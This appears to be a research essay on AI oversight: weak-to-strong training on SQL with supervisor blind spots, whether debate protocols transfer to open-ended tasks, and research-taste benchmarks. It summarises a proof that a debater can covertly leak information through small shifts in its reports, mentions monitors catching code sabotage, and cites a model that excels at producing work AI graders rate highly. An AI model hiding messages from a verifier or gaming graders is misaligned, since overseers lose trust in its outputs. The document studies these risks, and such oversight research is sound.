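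The student's task could be to decide whether a query answers a question correctly. The experimenters would label the queries using proofs and counterexample databases, then create a supervisor that approves every query whose only fault is join fan-out, the repetition of rows that inflates a sum. A second supervisor would make the same number of mistakes at random. If a student of the first supervisor approves more fan-out errors than a student of the second, it has learned the first supervisor's blind spot. The experimenters could run the same test with errors that involve NULL.

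PGR alone could miss this. Here is an invented result for 1,000 test queries, of which 100 have a fan-out error:

| | Fan-out errors approved | Mistakes on the other 900 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 100 | 200 | 70% |
| Student | 100 | 30 | 87% |
| Ceiling | 10 | 30 | 96% |

The student approves every fan-out error, and its PGR on those 100 queries is zero, even though its overall PGR is 17/26 = 0.65. The experimenters should also test the strong model before training. If it rejected 80 of the 100 fan-out errors at first and none afterward, the supervisor's labels suppressed an ability the model already had.

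The test data must contain rows that reveal each error. *ESQ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business queries, includes four questions designed to catch mistakes with missing values (NULLs). On one of them, a model's query left out the function that replaces NULLs with zero but still passed. SUM skips NULLs, so leaving out the function changes a total only when every value in a group is NULL, and the database had no such group.

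A supervisor who always misses fan-out errors is more consistent than any person, so the experimenters should vary how often the supervisor misses them. If the supervisor approves a random 40% of queries with fan-out errors, most of those queries still have the right label in the training data, and a student that finds the best-fitting rule should learn to reject them. At 60%, the best-fitting rule is to approve them. A strong model might still reject them because of what it already knows, and the experiment would show at what miss rates it does.

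The experimenters could also vary how easy the blind spot is to recognize. If the supervisor approves any query with a join to the payments table, the student can see the pattern in the query text, but if it approves only queries in which that join inflates a total, the student has to work out the pattern from the schema. The results with long questions suggest that students would copy the first kind of supervisor more readily.

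An artificial blind spot can't show which mistakes people make. To find out, experimenters could ask people with a little SQL training to label a few hundred queries, count how often they miss each type of error, and build an artificial supervisor that misses each type at the same rate. They could then compare a student trained on this supervisor's labels with one trained directly on the people's labels. If the second student inherited more of the mistakes, the people's errors would have a pattern that the counts by type didn't capture.

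## Do the results carry over to tasks that cannot be checked?

Developers most need oversight methods for work such as research plans, policy advice and long agentic tasks, in which an AI system makes many decisions over hours or days. Experiments on SQL, programming and puzzles help developers oversee such work only if the results transfer to it.

The transfer claim is that a protocol that makes a judge more accurate than a baseline does on checkable tasks will also make a similar judge more accurate on tasks that machines cannot check. Accuracy on those tasks has to be defined differently, such as by agreement with experts or with how things turn out. Elasky and colleagues, who tested debate only on tasks with stored answers, call transfer to fuzzier tasks a hypothesis.

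### What might transfer

| What transfers | What success would look like |
|---|---|
| The ranking of protocols | Debate beats consultancy on programs, and also on research plans |
| The conditions under which a protocol works | Debate helps with research plans when the critic recognizes bad plans better than the judge does, and the judge checks the critic's objections |
| The skills of trained judges and critics | A critic trained to find bugs also finds gaps in research plans |

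The ranking varies even among checkable tasks. For three of five pairs of models on programming and puzzles, a full debate clearly beat showing the judge only the answer, but on mathematics it did so for only one of three pairs.

The conditions under which debate helps could carry over even where the ranking changes. For example, they imply that debate won't help if the critic is no better than the judge at recognizing a bad research plan. If debate does fail in that case, the conditions will still be accurate where the ranking is not. They are therefore more useful than the ranking to a developer, who can measure whether the critic beats the judge on some expert-graded plans before relying on debate.

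It is harder to predict whether skills will carry over. A critic trained on programs might learn to look for unstated assumptions, which would also help it review a research plan. But it might instead learn habits that are only useful for code, such as testing a program with zero as the input.

### The case for transfer

The oracle is hidden from the judge, so the judge's job is the same whether or not an answer key exists. The critic helps by turning a large judgment into a small claim that the judge can check, and this doesn't depend on the oracle either.

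Suppose a research plan would test whether a monitoring model catches sabotage in code written by another model. The judge can't tell whether the plan is good. A critic points out that the plan trains the monitor on the same 200 programs it later uses for testing. The judge can confirm this by comparing two paragraphs, and it is a serious flaw whatever else the plan gets right.

Some evidence suggests that critics help on both kinds of task. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in code and in summaries, which have no single right answer. But the critics could also report problems that didn't exist, so finding more flaws doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

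### The case against transfer

Checkable tasks may be unusually favorable to critics, because a critic can prove an error with a short demonstration. For example, three rows of data can show that a query inflates a total, and a single input can show that a program fails. If researchers choose tasks because errors in them are easy to demonstrate, they are also choosing the disputes in which critics can help most.

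Open-ended work often fails without containing a false statement. In the monitoring example, a critic might object that the plan never tests a saboteur who knows about the monitor, and the proposer might reply that this belongs in a later study. Both describe the plan accurately, so the judge must decide how much the omission matters. That depends on how likely such a saboteur is and how many resources the extra tests would take, and either question may be as hard as the original. When two models debate how many primes a range contains, each step halves the range until the judge can test a single number, but a dispute about an omission may not narrow this way.

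Experts can also have different standards. One may prefer a plan that is certain to produce a modest result, while another prefers a plan that will probably fail but could change the field. A debate can make the disagreement clear without showing that either expert has made a mistake.

Framing is a problem even when the verdict is right. Suppose a city asks whether a bus lane shortened journeys, and the lane did. A debater can support that verdict with figures about commuters or about delayed deliveries, and the choice may affect whether the city builds another lane.

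*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes this freedom mathematically. Φ measures a debater's success at the official task, such as winning the debate, and Ψ measures its success at another goal. The debater maximizes Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight on the other goal, but considers only strategies that keep the expected value of Φ at or above an acceptable level γ. If many arguments would win, the debater can choose among them to serve the other goal.

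They apply this to a protocol in which one debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation and an opponent may challenge any report. After a challenge, the verifier makes its own estimate and rules against the debater only if the two differ by at least a set margin. For the least sensitive computations in one version of the protocol, the margin is about 1/600. The debater can therefore shift every report slightly up or down without losing, and the direction of the shift can carry information about an unrelated matter. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking a series of reports for persistent errors, which limits the shifts but gives the verifier more work.

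The result is a proof about a model of debate that includes no people or language models, and it concerns leaked information rather than mistaken beliefs. It applies equally to checkable and open-ended tasks, so it doesn't show that debate gets worse when answers can't be checked. But it identifies an effect that researchers using an answer key will miss if they score only the verdict. That effect matters more for policy advice, where the reader takes away much more than a yes or no.

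### Can models judge research proposals?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, one of which was about what research would help when defenses do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal was scored by four of them, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

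The researchers often disagreed. This table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, when guessing would give about 50%:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

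Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only for judgments made with strong confidence, fewer than one in five, and that increase could be due to chance.

Baig and colleagues therefore built the benchmark from clear cases, keeping pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and as little as about 41% for the others. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely above chance and the other models were indistinguishable from chance.

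Apart from Fable 5, models released in the summer of 2026 did no better than chance, like those from late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a related weakness in a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing work an AI grader will rate highly.

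### Why the models did badly

Much of Fable 5's difficulty came from 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt. It scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 right, compared with the half expected from guessing.

The models apparently applied the wrong standard. Both they and the researchers had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, yet the prompt seemed to drive 42% of the models' predictions on same-prompt pairs, compared with 5% on the others. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

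Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Models that saw examples often relied on simple rules in their explanations, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. This resembles weak-to-strong training, where a student can learn its supervisor's habits instead of the task.

The comparison with people is also less clear than it looks. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers who supplied the labels had discussed their judgments, while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The labels are therefore quick opinions about which proposal is better, and nobody carried out the proposals to check those opinions.

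*TASTE* tests judges working without help, so it can't show whether debate would improve them. It does suggest that a model can excel at tasks with exact answers without learning to judge research as experts do.

### Does skill on checkable tasks improve open-ended judgment?

AI agents may be better at predicting the results of experiments than at choosing which ones to run. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments, predicted their results and chose the one they thought was best. Their predictions were more accurate than a base rate, but *rTaste* found no evidence that the experiment an agent chose was better than the one it proposed first.

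Ai2's *AstaBench update* (April 2026), which covered more than 2,400 research problems, reported that models strong at coding and data analysis did not necessarily do reliable scientific work from start to finish.

A judge also has to avoid being misled by work that looks better than it is. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the research available in 2025 and proposed new projects in four fields. Experts compared some proposals with papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a judge who relied on presentation would overrate them.

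*Today's Overview* (2026), a digest of AI research, reports one encouraging result for trained judges. Developers trained a model on 700,000 pairs of papers, each with one highly cited paper and one with few citations. The model predicted citations better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, including in fields it hadn't seen, and its skill carried over to predicting peer reviewers' preferences. A computer can count citations, so this is transfer from a machine-readable label to human judgment. But citations and peer reviews both reflect what researchers value, so they are much closer to each other than SQL is to a research plan.

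None of these studies trains a judge on tasks like SQL and then tests it on open-ended work. In a comment in the discussion of *TASTE*, its creator says it is uncertain how well taste in verifiable research will generalize to research that is hard to verify. In the same comment, the creator gives a reason to doubt transfer even between hard-to-verify tasks, since models would probably be much stronger already if training on one such benchmark improved performance on the rest.

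### Tasks between the two extremes

Experimenters don't have to jump straight from SQL to policy advice. Several kinds of task have some parts that a machine or an event can settle and others that need human judgment:

| Task | What is exact | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics graded by rubric | The final answer | How much credit an incomplete argument deserves |
| Solutions with errors marked by experts | Sometimes the final answer | Whether the judge found the real error |
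| Research plans graded by rubric | Which published paper the plan started from | Whether a different plan is as good |
| Forecasts | What eventually happens | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Ambiguous SQL questions | What each query returns | What the asker meant |

#### Finding the real error

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of yes-or-no scoring. A judge may reject a flawed solution for a reason unrelated to the flaw, and an answer key still counts the verdict as correct. Such a judge has not shown a skill that could carry over to other tasks.

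The five datasets contain correct and flawed solutions, with experts' notes on the errors. One of them, CELS, covers law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with very strict grammar.

| Subject | What experts annotated | Usable examples |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Solutions to exam questions | 222 |
| Graduate-level science | Correct and deliberately flawed solutions | 382 |
| Mathematics and other theorem-based problems | Step-by-step solutions | 190 |
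| Programming | Arguments for and against a program | 1,266 |
| US law | Individual sentences | 522 |
| Surgery | Individual sentences | 2,282 |
| Lojban | Individual sentences | 1,218 |

Recchia and colleagues score a model separately on whether it recognizes a flawed solution and whether it identifies the same error as the expert. In one group of programming examples, every argument has the right verdict about a program but the wrong error. These examples would be a good test of whether a judge tends to accept a critic's verdict without checking the reason.

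The range of subjects also makes the collection useful for studying transfer. It includes both programs, which a machine can run, and sentences about surgery, which only someone with medical knowledge can assess. If a protocol's benefit shrank steadily from programming to surgery, it might shrink further on tasks that are even harder to check.

The collection still leaves out much of what makes open-ended work difficult. It concentrates on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong, and its sentence-level datasets exclude sentences without a majority verdict from the experts. The check on whether the right error was found is also inexact, because a Claude model decides whether two descriptions refer to the same mistake.

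#### Rubrics

When an examiner grades mathematics by rubric, they give points for each part of the written argument, so a critic who notices an unproved assumption earns credit even when the final answer is right.

*Idea2Plan* (2025) uses rubrics to grade research plans. Each of its 200 examples pairs an idea from a leading 2025 machine-learning paper with a rubric listing the main components of a valid plan for testing it. The benchmark also compares model judges with expert annotations, a comparison an experimenter needs before using those judges as an oracle. A rubric based on one paper may still give too little credit to a good plan that tests the idea differently.

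#### Forecasts

With a forecast, the experimenter can record the judge's verdict now and check it once the outcome is known. The answer can't leak because it doesn't exist yet, and the arguments involve the same kind of judgment as policy advice. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the verdict was sound, since an event with a 30% chance still happens three times in ten, so experimenters need many questions.

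Forecasting is becoming less suitable for testing how well people oversee forecasts they couldn't match, but more suitable for studying a real gap in ability. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He adds that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody sees what would have happened if another had won. An experimenter could use ordinary forecasts to choose an oversight protocol, then test whether judges using it agree more with experts on conditional forecasts.

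Citation counts also become available later. *TastyBench* ranked papers by how quickly they gained citations and found that GPT-5.1 and similar models were about equally poor at predicting the ranking. But a paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable, so a judge who predicts citations well isn't necessarily good at recognizing sound research.

#### Ambiguous SQL questions

SQL allows an unusually controlled comparison because some disputes about a query are about what it returns, while others are about what the asker meant, as with the shop manager's question about customers' spending.

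Experimenters could keep the same tables, judges and debaters and change only the dispute. Half the debates would be about whether a join inflates a total, and half about what the manager meant, which the manager would have recorded beforehand. If debate helped with joins but not with meanings, differences in subject matter or judges couldn't explain the result. The two kinds of dispute would have to be about equally hard for an unaided judge. BIRD could supply some of the material, since auditors have already marked its ambiguous questions, but the experimenters would need people to say what they would mean if they asked those questions.

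### A test of transfer

The most direct test is to choose a protocol on checkable tasks and then score it, unchanged, on tasks that experts have labeled:

1. Compare protocols on several checkable domains, and choose the one that most improves the judge. Keep at least one domain aside to confirm the choice.
2. Fix the prompts, the models, the number of speeches and the judge's tools, and record how large an improvement to expect.
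3. Have experts label open-ended examples without seeing any of the debaters' arguments. At least two experts should label each example independently.
4. Run the chosen protocol on these examples, along with consultancy and a judge who sees only the work itself.
5. Score the critic alone as well, to find out whether it recognizes bad work better than the judge does.

Changing the prompts after step 2 would turn the experiment into a search for a protocol that suits the new examples. If the prompts have to mention SQL or programs, the experimenters should write the open-ended versions before they see any results.

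*TASTE* suits this design because each example is a pair of proposals, so two debaters can each defend one. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) is a candidate for long agentic work. It has 502 two-choice questions divided between research and engineering. The model answers each question twice, with the choices in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it is right both times. A model that guesses at random will score about 25%, and one that always picks the first choice will score zero.

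Expert disagreement determines how large the test must be. Suppose each example has a right answer and two experts are equally likely to miss it, independently of each other. If they agree on a share *A* of the examples, the measured difference between two protocols is the true difference multiplied by √(2*A* − 1). Here is what happens when a protocol raises a judge's true accuracy from 60% to 70%:

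| Experts agree on | Measured improvement | Examples needed per protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 350 |
| 77% | 7.3 points | 690 |
| 68% | 6 points | 1,050 |
| 53% | 2.4 points | 6,500 |

The last column assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level, with different examples for each protocol. Using the same examples for both protocols would reduce the number needed. *TASTE* has 92 pairs, so an experiment on it alone could easily miss an improvement of this size.

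Keeping only clear cases, as Baig and colleagues did, reduces the resources the test needs but removes the contested ones, where transfer is most doubtful. Experimenters could report results for clear and contested cases separately, using the larger sample for the contested ones.

If the protocol helps on the expert-labeled tasks, that is evidence its ranking transfers, at least to those tasks. If it doesn't help, the experimenters should compare the critic's own score with the judge's. A critic that scores no better than the judge has nothing useful to add, and the conditions from the checkable experiments would have predicted the failure. If the critic is clearly better and the judge still doesn't improve, the experimenters should read the transcripts to see whether the judge had any way to check the objections. If the judge checked them and still went wrong, that would be evidence against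 the conditions.

One successful test wouldn't show that an oversight protocol works for other kinds of tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute has called for oversight benchmarks that cover the broad range of tasks people will use models for. With several expert-labeled datasets, researchers could use some to improve a protocol and keep the rest for a final test.

Experts can also share a mistake, in which case they will agree with each other and mark down a judge whom a good argument has persuaded otherwise. *rTaste* notes that judgments of research ideas can change once someone carries them out. Although it would be expensive, experimenters could test for shared mistakes about research proposals by funding a random sample, including some the experts disliked, and comparing the results with both the experts' labels and the judge's verdicts.
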